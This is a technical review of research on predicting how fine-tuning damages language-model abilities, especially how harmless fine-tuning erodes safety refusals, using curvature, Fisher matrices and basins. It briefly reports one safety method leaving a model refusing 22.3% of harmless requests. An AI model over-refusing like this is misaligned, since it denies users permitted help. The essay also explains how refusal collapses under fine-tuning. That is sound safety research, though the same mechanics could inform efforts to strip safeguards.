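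Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare benchmark scores with and without the projection, but they don't compare predicted with measured damage for each ability. Their method already computes the reference gradients, and multiplying these by the updates from ordinary safety training would have given a first-order forecast of the change in each reference loss.

Sun, Liu and colleagues use a related projection in *SAVeR²*. It changes the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient for reasoning. They also prove an upper limit on the remaining tax:

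tax ≤ (L/2) × sum of η²‖d‖² over all steps

Here d is the combined direction for safety and reasoning at each step, and L is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction. Replacing the curvature along the update with L gives a valid upper limit but a poor forecast. In the two-weight example, treating the whole update as one step gives limits of 0.26 for arithmetic and 0.104 for translation, while the quadratic forecasts were 0.0105 and 0.100. The limit is higher for arithmetic, although the forecast was higher for translation, because L does not depend on the update's direction.

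The researchers say their method effectively eliminates the tax. The average score over five tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8 for a model with 7 billion weights, and rose slightly for one with 14 billion. But the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, which gains on other tests partly offset in the average. It also refused 22.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.7%, despite extra training to prevent this.

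### Restoring refusal with curvature

Bach and colleagues use curvature directly, to repair a model after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. They first fine-tuned three models with LoRA on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. They then looked for a further update that would raise the loss on harmful examples as much as possible while raising the loss on ordinary ones by no more than 0.1. Their solution has the form

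Δ = H⁻¹g

where H is the Hessian of the loss on ordinary examples and g is the gradient of the loss on harmful ones. This is a Newton step, which goes farthest where ordinary examples have little curvature. To avoid computing H, they use L-BFGS, which estimates the effect of H⁻¹ from how gradients changed over recent steps. They restrict the calculation to the LoRA weights.

| Model | Harmful responses, before and after repair (%) | GSM8K, before and after (%) | TruthfulQA, before and after (%) |
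|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 25.5 → 3.0 | 72.4 → 76.5 | 39.0 → 43.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 24.7 → 1.5 | 60.2 → 75.1 | 44.5 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 21.4 → 0.0 | 19.6 → 22.1 | 32.3 → 36.8 |

The repair made the models much safer, and their math and truthfulness scores rose. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, changed by less than a point. The loss on held-out Dolly examples rose by about 0.1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.2 for Qwen. Qwen's math score rose by 15 points even though the model got worse at imitating Dolly.

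A likely explanation is that the repair partly undid the fine-tuning. Qwen had scored 76.4% on GSM8K and 56.3% on TruthfulQA before the fine-tuning, so the repaired model's scores were close to the original ones. Shrinking the LoRA update might have had much the same effect, as weight averaging does for the alignment tax. The comparison includes three other safety methods but not shrinking the update, so it doesn't show how much the curvature contributed.

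The main results also don't include forecasts for individual abilities to compare with these scores. The closest thing is the tolerance of 0.1, which amounts to a prediction that the loss on ordinary examples will rise by at most that much. Qwen's loss on the held-out Dolly examples rose by about twice that. This is only a loose check, because the tolerance applied to a different set of examples. A single limit for all ordinary text also could not have predicted that scores would improve more on math than on science questions.

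## Loss of refusal after harmless fine-tuning

After a developer fine-tunes a chat model on harmless material, such as math problems or everyday instructions, the model often answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. Researchers have tested curvature as a predictor most directly on this side effect, partly because refusal is easy to measure and the damage is often large.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues took the chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and gave some copies extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then trained all the weights of each copy on 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.

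| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after (%) | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat version | 6.2 → 75.4 | 68.6 → 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0 → 85.7 | 66.5 → 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0 → 59.6 | 63.1 → 47.2 |
| Qwen, chat version | 7.3 → 63.6 | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0 → 72.4 | 74.0 → 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0 → 67.5 | 73.7 → 68.7 |

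The paper's description of the loss of general ability as comparatively limited fits Qwen but not Llama, which lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU. In every row, the share of harmful requests answered differed by at most 11 points between training on 100 instructions and training on 5,000, so most of the damage to refusal happens early. Larger models are vulnerable too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights became substantially more harmful after harmless fine-tuning.

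The simplest explanation is that the gradient of the harmless data conflicts with the gradient for refusal from the start. This conflict makes the damage worse, but refusal can collapse even when there is little of it. Guo and colleagues tested the explanation by training Llama on everyday instructions selected for low conflict. The models answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests under one selection method and 62% to 71% under another, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random instructions.

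### A path that bends toward refusal

Curvature offers a way for this to happen. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026), Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that training can begin in a direction that is safe for refusal and then turn. Let F be the Fisher matrix for refusal, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and K the Hessian of that loss, all computed on the original model. P is a projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the d sharpest directions of F. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

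1. Low-rank sensitivity: refusal is sensitive in only a few directions. The d sharpest each have a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: training starts out nearly perpendicular to those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PKg‖ ≥ γ, where F^½ is the matrix whose square is F. Kg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it, so this part requires the path to turn toward the sensitive directions at some minimum rate.

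A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Both weights start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy, and the refusal loss is ½λy². The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training first raises x, which has no effect on refusal. Once x is above zero, the fine-tuning loss also has slope cx along y, so training pushes y down. After time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. With λ = 100, c = 0.5 and t = 0.5, y reaches −0.0625 and the refusal loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.0625² = 0.195.

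Three forecasters could use the same, perfectly correct curvature matrix for refusal and different guesses of the update:

| How the forecaster gets the update | Update (x, y) | Forecast damage |
|---|---|---|
| One large step along the first gradient | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Two-term path, −tg + ½t²Kg | (0.5, −0.0625) | 0.195 |
| The finished update | (0.505, −0.063) | 0.197 |

The forecast of zero fails only because of its first premise, that the forecaster knows the update or can predict it. Springer and colleagues write that computing the curvature of the fine-tuning loss remains prohibitive. That is true of the whole matrix K, but the two-term path needs only a single Hessian-vector product, Kg. A developer could calculate it on the original model before training and multiply the result by refusal's Fisher matrix. This would give a forecast before training, though for a real run it would describe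 only the early part of the path and would ignore how Adam rescales each step.

*The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, uses the same quadratic form to define a set of safe updates, those where ½ΔᵀFΔ stays below a limit. The set is an ellipsoid, long in flat directions and short in sharp ones. With a limit of 0.1, the two-weight model stays inside until t is about 0.42. One can use the ellipsoid to check a given update, but not to predict whether training will stay inside without knowing the path.

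Researchers have also proposed mechanisms other than bending. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower limit on the spillover from fine-tuning with a squared-error loss. The limit depends on "tangent-space overlap", roughly how far the training examples and unrelated examples depend on the same directions in weight space. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) hypothesizes that harmless training pulls a model back along a persistent direction set early in its training history. If this is right, a forecaster could guess part of the update without looking at curvature.

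### The fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues turn the condition into a law about how fast refusal deteriorates. Their first theorem gives a lower limit on the damage from any short update:

damage ≥ ½‖F^½PΔ‖² − (error that grows as ‖Δ‖³)

The second theorem gives a lower limit on how far training moves the weights in the sensitive directions:

‖F^½PΔ‖ ≥ ½γt² − (drift from any initial overlap) − (error that grows as t³)

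Putting the main term of the second expression into the first gives ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8. In the two-weight model, γ is √100 × 0.5 = 5, and the formula gives the expected 25 × 0.0625/8 = 0.195. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

In the paper's stated law, damage is proportional to λγ²t⁴. But γ already includes the curvature through F^½, so the extra λ counts it twice, which would add a factor of 100 in the two-weight model. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴, without λ. The error is harmless for a single behavior, because λ is constant, but it would distort the comparisons a forecaster wants to make between behaviors with different curvatures.

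A more serious gap is that the theorems allow the error to cancel the damage completely at short times. Along the path, ‖Δ‖ grows in proportion to t, so the error in the first theorem grows as t³, which is larger than the t⁴ damage when t is small. This cancellation happens in the two-weight model if the loss of ½λy² is replaced by a shift of y + ½cx² in the log-odds of refusing. At the starting point refusal is still sensitive only to y, and all three parts of the condition hold. But as training moves x to t and y to −½ct², the two terms cancel, and the refusal rate barely changes. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model, but its possibility means that the condition makes damage possible rather than "structurally inevitable", as the paper claims, and that γ alone doesn't determine how large the damage will be.

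Damage also grows as the fourth power of t only for an intermediate period. Any initial overlap with the sensitive directions produces drift proportional to t and damage proportional to t², which is larger at the very start, and later the expansion stops being accurate. If the first gradient in the two-weight model had a component of just 0.05 along y, coupling would overtake it only after t = 0.2. The sensitive directions also rotate as the weights move. An appendix accounts for this by subtracting a term ρt² from the drift, which it describes as a mild correction. But this term has the same power of t as the coupling, and the lower limit disappears if ρ is more than half of γ.

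The law also assumes that the original model is optimal for refusal, so that the refusal loss has no slope. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 3.1 answered 6.2% of harmful requests, and training on 256 more refusal examples brought this to zero, so the loss evidently still had some slope. A slope changes the law by adding a term that grows as t². If the refusal loss in the two-weight model also had a slope of −1 along y, then at t = 0.25 the slope would contribute 0.016 to the damage and the curvature 0.012. A slope of the opposite sign would make refusal stronger at first.

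### Does the law explain sudden failure?

Springer and colleagues propose the fourth-power law as an explanation for reports that refusal holds for several training steps and then fails quickly. Under this law, a run does only a sixteenth of its damage by the halfway point and 59% of it in the last fifth. That would look fairly sudden, but so would many other processes. Even a steady change in the weights can produce an abrupt change in behavior. For example, if training lowers the log-odds of refusing at a constant rate from 6 to −2, the model still refuses more than 95% of the time after a third of the run, but only 12% of the time at the end.

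In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful material and used the resulting change in its weights as a "danger direction". They then trained Qwen3, with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 ordinary instructions and measured at each step how far its weights had moved along that direction.

Coupling predicts that drift starts slowly and then accelerates. The measured drift instead rose quickly to about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4, then slowed while the score dropped below 1. The sudden drop therefore came from how behavior responded to the weights, not from any acceleration in the drift. This is evidence against the fourth-power account of sudden failure, but it doesn't refute it, because the danger direction may not match the sharp directions of refusal's Fisher matrix, and the run used LoRA, for which the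 theory may work less well.

Some collapses are gradual. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that emergent misalignment mostly rose smoothly as the logarithm of the training loss fell. One of its cases was a Qwen model with 32 billion weights trained on risky financial advice.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested the claims that refusal's Fisher matrix is concentrated in a few directions and that updates which overlap with those directions do more damage. They did not measure the coupling γ or the initial overlap in any language model.

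To build the matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and used random projection to compress the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell steeply, but this is weaker support than it seems, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions refusal depends on.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, compressed each finished weight change in the same way, and multiplied the matrix on both sides by the compressed change. The result, the Overlap Score, is twice the quadratic forecast. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

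| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Everyday instructions, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Everyday instructions, adversarial subset | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
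| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful responses | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Scores for financial and medical advice resembled those for openly harmful data, and the three harmless datasets scored substantially lower. However, the scores for the adversarial subset of everyday instructions did not clearly stand out from the harmless ones, although this subset raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. Developers most need a warning about this dataset because nothing in it looks wrong, whereas anyone who reads the medical advice can see that it is bad. Grade-school math also raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the adversarial subset, yet the paper counts it among the datasets with low overlap.

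Springer and colleagues show the separation in plots but do not report a rank correlation or compare the scores with the length of the update. Length matters because random projection adds noise to the score, and this noise grows with the squared length of the update. When a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix is compressed to 4,096 numbers, the noise adds on average about 1,000 times the score a random update should get. If the harmful datasets moved the weights farther, they could have scored higher without their updates pointing toward refusal's sharp directions. Dividing each score by the squared length would have shown whether direction also affected the scores.

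With LoRA, the Overlap Score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest that coupling is stronger under LoRA, so a first-order score misses it. This second explanation doesn't work, because the score uses the finished update, which already includes every change of direction during training. Noise, or an update too large for the original curvature to describe, is a more plausible explanation.

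The Overlap Score can be computed only after training because it includes the final weight change, although the paper says it requires only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. *Skin-Deep* (2026) looks for fragile refusal before any fine-tuning, but it uses the model's activations, not curvature. The Overlap Score also compares datasets only by their effect on safety, so the experiment doesn't test whether curvature can rank the behaviors that one dataset will affect.

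### Flat and fragile

Guo and colleagues measured curvature for two abilities, refusal and answering science questions, at several stages of training. They used 100 harmful requests from the refusal-training data, each paired with a refusal, and 100 science questions with correct answers. They computed an empirical Fisher matrix for every type of weight matrix in every layer of Llama.

In the chat version, curvature was more concentrated for refusal than for science. The sharpest direction held 49.1% of the curvature in the top 64 directions for refusal, compared with 27.1% for science. In the next-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. This fits the first part of the instability condition, though the data may exaggerate the difference. Refusals tend to share their wording, so their gradients point in similar directions, while the answers to science questions are all different.

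Even if refusal is concentrated in a few directions, those directions may also affect other abilities. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found in five models that the directions that strengthen safe behavior also strengthen useful behavior. If so, an update that could weaken refusal could often weaken other abilities too, and the ranking of side effects will depend on how sharply each ability's loss curves along the shared directions.

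Extra refusal training reduced refusal's sharpest curvature by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, so the quadratic forecast would predict about a hundredth of the damage from an update of the same size and direction. Yet after fine-tuning on just 100 everyday instructions, the Llama copy trained on 10,000 extra refusals answered 59.6% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the chat version, which had much sharper curvature. A developer who had measured curvature on the aligned model would have concluded that its refusals were very robust.

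The curvature rose again only as refusal failed. After the 100 instructions, the last layer's second MLP matrix had become 11.2 times sharper for refusal but only 1.2 times sharper for science questions. The middle layers had become even flatter for refusal. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts routing, the late step that turns recognition into a refusal. This may be a good explanation, but the renewed sharpening is visible only in the damaged model, so it can't be used to forecast the damage.

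The evidence for routing varies in quality. The researchers copied the aligned model's last-layer internal state into the damaged model at the position where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. That figure was close to guaranteed, because hardly anything happens between the last layer's output and the choice of a token. Copying the states of earlier layers is a more informative test, and it restored less. The recovery experiments provide stronger evidence. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 instructions. Without any training, starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256. Much of the collapse therefore seems to depend on the first few tokens, which would get very little weight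 in a forecast averaged over a whole response.

Bach and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that fine-tuning barely changes the curvature for harmful content. They moved the weights of a Llama 3 model along two directions, computed the loss at each point of a 20 × 20 grid, and compared the curvature of the resulting surface before and after fine-tuning. The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general text. But their measure is based on a correlation, which ignores scale, so the difference would have been zero even if fine-tuning had made the whole surface 11 times sharper. Measuring along only two directions through the entire network could also easily miss a change in one matrix of the last layer.

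### Whether the empirical Fisher is to blame

Springer and colleagues describe safety as sharp and brittle, while Guo and colleagues found it flat just before it broke. The findings conflict less when compared at the same stage of training. Springer and colleagues measured ordinary chat models, and Guo and colleagues also found that the chat version of Llama was sharp. They found flatness only after the extra refusal training.

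Using the empirical Fisher could account for much of that flatness. It shrinks with the square of the model's error on the given labels, and here the labels were refusals to requests that the researchers had sampled from the refusal-training data. If the extra training raised the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical Fisher for a single refuse-or-comply choice would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, while the true Fisher would fall from 0.09 to 0.0099, a factor of 9. The later rise could have the same cause, since a drop in the probability from 0.99 to 0.967 would multiply the empirical value by 11 and the true value by about 3. However, larger errors should raise the gradients throughout the network, and the middle layers became flatter, so something specific to the last layer must also have changed.

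Springer and colleagues also used given responses, so the choice between the empirical and the true Fisher doesn't by itself distinguish the two studies. However, they had not first trained their models on those responses. Repeating the measurement with tokens sampled from the model, and on harmful requests held out from the refusal training, would show how much of the hundredfold drop is real.

Even the true Fisher might not have predicted the loss of refusal. If a model refuses with probability 0.999, the Fisher information in the log-odds is only 0.001. Training that lowers the log-odds by 8 reduces the probability to 0.25. The quadratic forecast of the KL divergence is ½ × 0.001 × 8² = 0.032, but the exact value is 1.37, more than 40 times as large. Strong refusal training puts the model on a plateau where small changes in the weights have almost no effect on refusal, and the curvature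 there does not measure how far the plateau extends.

### Curvature as a brake

If an aligned model's curvature is poor at predicting the loss of refusal, it may also be a poor basis for preventing it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data. They compared EWC, using Fisher values from the aligned model, with several methods that store a few hundred safety examples. A-GEM computes the slope of the loss on stored examples and removes the part of each update that would raise that loss. Dark experience replay (DER) keeps the model's outputs on stored examples close to their earlier values.

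| Method | Harmful requests answered after math training (%) | Math score | Harmful requests answered after code training (%) | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC protected refusal only partly during math training. It did better during code training, but the model learned less than half as much of the new skill, as measured by its score. A different penalty strength might have given a better compromise. But EWC depends on curvature measured once, at the aligned model, where Guo and colleagues found refusal to be flattest.

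Springer and colleagues claim that first-order methods can't defend refusal, except for projections that are updated as the loss landscape changes. A-GEM's success shows that this exception is important. In the two-weight model, the refusal loss has no slope at the start, so a projection computed once would remove nothing. As soon as y drifts below zero, a slope appears, and a method that recomputes the projection would block further drift without a curvature matrix. A-GEM was less reliable when a tenth of the training examples were harmful. The model then answered 16.6% of harmful requests after math training, compared with 2.3% under DER.

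## How far a local approximation holds

A forecaster who knows the finished update and the exact curvature matrix can still mispredict the damage, because the matrix describes the loss only near the original weights. The third premise of the forecasting argument is that this description stays accurate over the distance the weights move. The error from distance is separate from curvature coupling, which makes the update itself hard to predict.

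### The remainder

The quadratic forecast leaves out every term beyond the second order, and together these terms make up the remainder. Suppose the curvature along the update is κ at the start and changes by at most M per unit of distance. The remainder is then at most M‖Δ‖³/6, while the quadratic term is ½κ‖Δ‖². Dividing one by the other gives

largest relative error = M‖Δ‖ / 3κ

If κ is 50 and M is 300, the error is at most 20% for an update of length 0.1, but it can reach 100% at length 0.5.

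Nobody knows M for a large model, but a developer with an update can check the forecast without knowing M. They can multiply the update by a scale s, add it to the original weights and measure the change in loss. If the slope is zero and the quadratic form holds, doubling s makes the increase in loss four times as large. If the slope isn't zero, averaging the changes in loss for s and −s cancels the linear and cubic terms.

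The one-weight refusal model can fail this check in either direction. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model as training lowers the log-odds of refusing, for two starting probabilities of refusal. "Growth" is the increase over the row above.

| Fall in log-odds | KL, starting at 0.5 | Growth | KL, starting at 0.999 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | | 0.0007 | |
| 2 | 0.434 | 3.6× | 0.0044 | 6.1× |
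| 4 | 1.325 | 3.1× | 0.048 | 11.0× |
| 8 | 3.307 | 2.5× | 1.373 | 28.5× |

The quadratic forecast is becoming too high if growth is below four and too low if growth is above four. For a fall of 8, the forecasts are 8 and 0.032. By these forecasts, the model that starts at 0.5 changes 250 times as much as the other, but it actually changes only 2.4 times as much.

The check needs an update, so it can't be done before any training. But a developer could run it on an update scaled up from a short pilot run, using a few forward passes for each behavior.

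### Tests on language models

Watts and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing quadratic forecasts with the measured rise in pretraining loss. They repeated the fine-tuning at many learning rates instead of scaling one update, so the update's direction could vary as well as its length. The forecasts were close for models pretrained on 12 billion tokens but increasingly overestimated the rise as pretraining grew to 192 billion. That is discouraging because 192 billion tokens for 60 million weights is 3,200 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio for OLMo-2 1B, a model that people use.

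The forecasts were more accurate for models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favors flat regions of the loss. The study measured only one loss, but if forecasts are also more accurate for behaviors with flatter losses, they will exaggerate the damage most for behaviors with the sharpest losses. That would overstate the differences between behaviors without necessarily changing their ranking.

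Meterez and colleagues tested how long training on a quadratic approximation of the loss matches real pretraining. They trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint at every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they continued training on a quadratic expansion of the loss and then measured the true loss of the resulting weights. Around the middle of training, the drop in true loss stayed within 10% of the drop from real training for at most 2.6% of the token budget. Near the end, it stayed that close for 5.8% to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest stretch they tested.

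Ten percent of the budget is 300 million tokens, far more than the 10 million that Watts and colleagues used for fine-tuning. However, the learning rate is low near the end of pretraining, so the weights probably don't move far. The data also stayed the same, and the experiment measured the loss the model was being trained on, not some other behavior.

A second version of the experiment treated only the logits as linear in the weights and kept the usual loss. This approximation generally stayed accurate for longer, especially in the middle of training. In the one-weight refusal model, where the log-odds are linear in the weight, a forecast made this way would be exact in every row of the table. This is a reason to predict changes in the logits and then compute the loss from them.

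### Basins

Benchmark scores can behave differently from losses. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and measured how often the models complied with 80 harmful requests. Refusal held steady near the original weights and then collapsed abruptly, a pattern they call a safety basin. General ability declined gradually from the start.

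In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found basins for general knowledge, math and coding, in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Within a basin, the scores didn't change. In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for coding was smaller than the one for safety, so Chen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to damage coding sooner. Ranking the fragility of abilities by basin size works at realistic distances and needs no curvature matrix, but it doesn't account for what the fine-tuning is about.

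A score that is flat inside its basin has no slope or curvature there, so a local expansion of the score would forecast zero damage up to the edge. The loss doesn't have this problem, because the landscape was smooth when Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood of answers instead of their correctness. Much of the cliff therefore seems to come from converting loss into a score. They argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because the model's sentences often changed inside the basin while its final answers stayed correct.

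The distances in these experiments are much longer than those in fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues tried steps of up to half the length of each layer's weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, found that full fine-tuning moved the weights by about 0.25% of their length on average, or 1/200 of Peng's largest step. Their models had already trained on all the tasks, which probably reduced the distance. Yet training on 100 everyday instructions can destroy refusal, so a wide basin in random directions is weak evidence that fine-tuning will preserve it.

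The direction of the update explains the difference. Chen and colleagues rescaled finished updates for the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 to match the size of the random steps. The basin along the update from the Qwen team's own further training looked much like the random one, but the basin along an update from training on everyday instructions was narrower. Safety collapsed quickly along an update from ten steps of training on harmful examples, while math, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as in random directions. *AsFT* (2025) likewise reports that models tolerate much longer steps along the direction of their safety training than along harmful directions.

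Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do to a model with a basin of known size, but the limit is very loose. For Qwen 2.5, they established that the safety score averages at least 90% under random noise of 0.003 per weight, which has a total length of about 250. For a fine-tuning update of length 0.01, the theorem guarantees a safety score of just 2%.

### Where the Hessian is zero

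The quadratic term can also vanish. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² has zero slope and zero Hessian at the origin, because every second derivative contains a factor of w₁ or w₂. The forecast is therefore zero for any update. But a step from the origin to (0.5, 0.5) raises the loss by 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625, and doubling the step multiplies the increase by 16. At (1, 0), where the loss is also zero, the curvature along w₂ is 2, so two models with the same loss can have different forecasts for the same update.

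Products of weights like this one occur throughout neural networks, and LoRA adds more. Suppose one weight in the original matrix has a curvature of 2 and LoRA changes it by b × a. The loss is then ½ × 2 × (ba)² = b²a², the same function as before. A forecast made at b = a = 0 in terms of b and a gives zero. A forecast in terms of the change in the original weight, ba = 0.25, gives exactly 0.0625. Developers normally start with only one of the two LoRA matrices at zero, which avoids the worst case, but computing the forecast from the full change, BA, is still safer.

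Degenerate directions are normal in large networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that these networks have no unique optimum and training usually stops at a point that isn't an optimum, so the Hessian is singular (flat in some directions) or has negative curvature.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the Hessian with a measure of how quickly the volume of weights with a loss below some tolerance shrinks as the tolerance falls. For an ordinary bowl, w₁² + w₂², cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the region to a hundredth of its area. For w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1, the same cut shrinks the region only to about a sixth. The local learning coefficient is the exponent that describes this shrinkage near a trained model, and researchers estimate it by sampling nearby weights. It handles degenerate points correctly, but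 it is a single number for each behavior and does not depend on an update's direction, so on its own it is another fragility baseline. Susceptibilities, a related tool, measure how averages over the sampled weights respond to a slight change in the training data. They are closer to what a forecaster needs because they depend on the new data, but they apply only to small changes.

### Critical sharpness

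Kalra and colleagues use a step-length search that doesn't require an expansion of the loss. If d is the direction of the next training step, they look for the smallest learning rate η at which L(θ − ηd) exceeds L(θ). They double or halve η until they have bracketed this value, then narrow the bracket to about 6%. Critical sharpness is 2/η at the value they find. If the loss is quadratic along d, this equals dᵀHd / (h·d), where h is the gradient of L at θ. Unlike many Hessian-vector products, the search works with the fast attention code that developers use for large models.

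In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell early in pretraining and then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising during the next training stage, on 50 billion tokens of more selective data. A curvature estimate from an earlier checkpoint would therefore be out of date for the finished model.

Relative critical sharpness applies the same search to one loss along the direction that lowers another. The experiment that varied the share of web text in math training also tested steps longer than the critical step. Grade-school math scores improved most with steps long enough to raise the loss on other text, while MMLU scores were best preserved with shorter steps.

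This comes close to forecasting side effects. It can be computed before training from the original model, a candidate dataset and the true loss for each behavior. But it gives the distance at which damage begins, not how much damage follows. It also fails when a behavior's loss is at a minimum, as the quadratic forecast assumes. Every step then raises the loss, so the critical step is zero and the sharpness is infinite, even if the damage is tiny.

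The two-weight example shows how this can make a ranking wrong. When translation has a slope of −1.5, its loss stays below the starting value until the weights move 1.5 times as far as the original update. Arithmetic is at a minimum, so its relative critical sharpness is infinite. But at twice the original update, the loss has risen by 0.10 for translation and only 0.042 for arithmetic.

If a local approximation is inaccurate at the step length the developer expects, the developer can instead measure each behavior's loss at that length. This takes one forward pass over each behavior's reference data, and the measured loss includes the effects of the slope, the curvature and all higher-order terms. The forecast still assumes that training will continue in the direction of its first step.

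### Fine-tuning as a linear problem

If a model's outputs were linear in its weights and its loss were a squared error, the quadratic expansion would be exact at any distance, and a formula would give the final weights without any training. In *LQF*, Achille, Golatkar and colleagues built such image classifiers by replacing a pretrained network with its first-order expansion and training that. Across a range of image tasks, the median test error was 12% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 47% higher for an earlier linear method. To narrow the gap, they had to switch to a squared-error loss, use a different activation function and correct each step with K-FAC.

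Linear models can therefore be nearly as good as ordinary ones, at least on images. But ordinary fine-tuning isn't necessarily linear. When Achille and colleagues fine-tuned a network in the usual way, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest fell from 1,482 to 180, so the initial curvature was a poor description of the final curvature.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight language model, with LoRA and compared it with a linearized copy trained on the same task. They also tried a penalty that pulled the weights toward their original values.

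| Task and penalty | Distance moved | KL between the two models | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, none | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7 |
| Judging grammar, strongest | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6 |
| Classifying sentiment, none | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| Classifying sentiment, strongest | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

The penalty brought the two models closer together, as the theory predicts, but the paper's title overstates these results. On a two-way choice, a KL divergence of 0.54 corresponds roughly to one model giving an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other giving it about 0.4. Even the strongest penalty, which lowered accuracy, left a divergence of 0.32.

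Li and colleagues report much smaller errors. They trained a model on all their tasks, then used gradients at that point to estimate the loss after fine-tuning on any subset of the tasks, without running the fine-tuning. They tested the underlying first-order approximation on 12 models with up to 8 billion weights. When the weights changed by 0.05% of their length, the error for Llama 3 was 0.00003, and at 0.25% it was 0.0005. For the other models, the error at 0.25% was between 0.004 and 0.007. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports similar errors of around 0.007 for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights.

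Li and colleagues report squared errors relative to the whole output, which understates how much the errors matter for forecasting. An error of 0.005 means the prediction is off by about 7%. If a loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05, a prediction of no change has an error of only 0.0006 on this scale. To show that the approximation can forecast side effects, one would have to divide the error by the change in the output instead.

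The final loss estimates are more convincing, since Li and colleagues report errors within 1% of the losses after real fine-tuning. The estimates come from solving a small regression on the gradients, which accounts for how training examples interact. Simply comparing gradients worked badly, as the cosine similarity of two tasks' average gradients had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after training on both.

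### What influence functions predict

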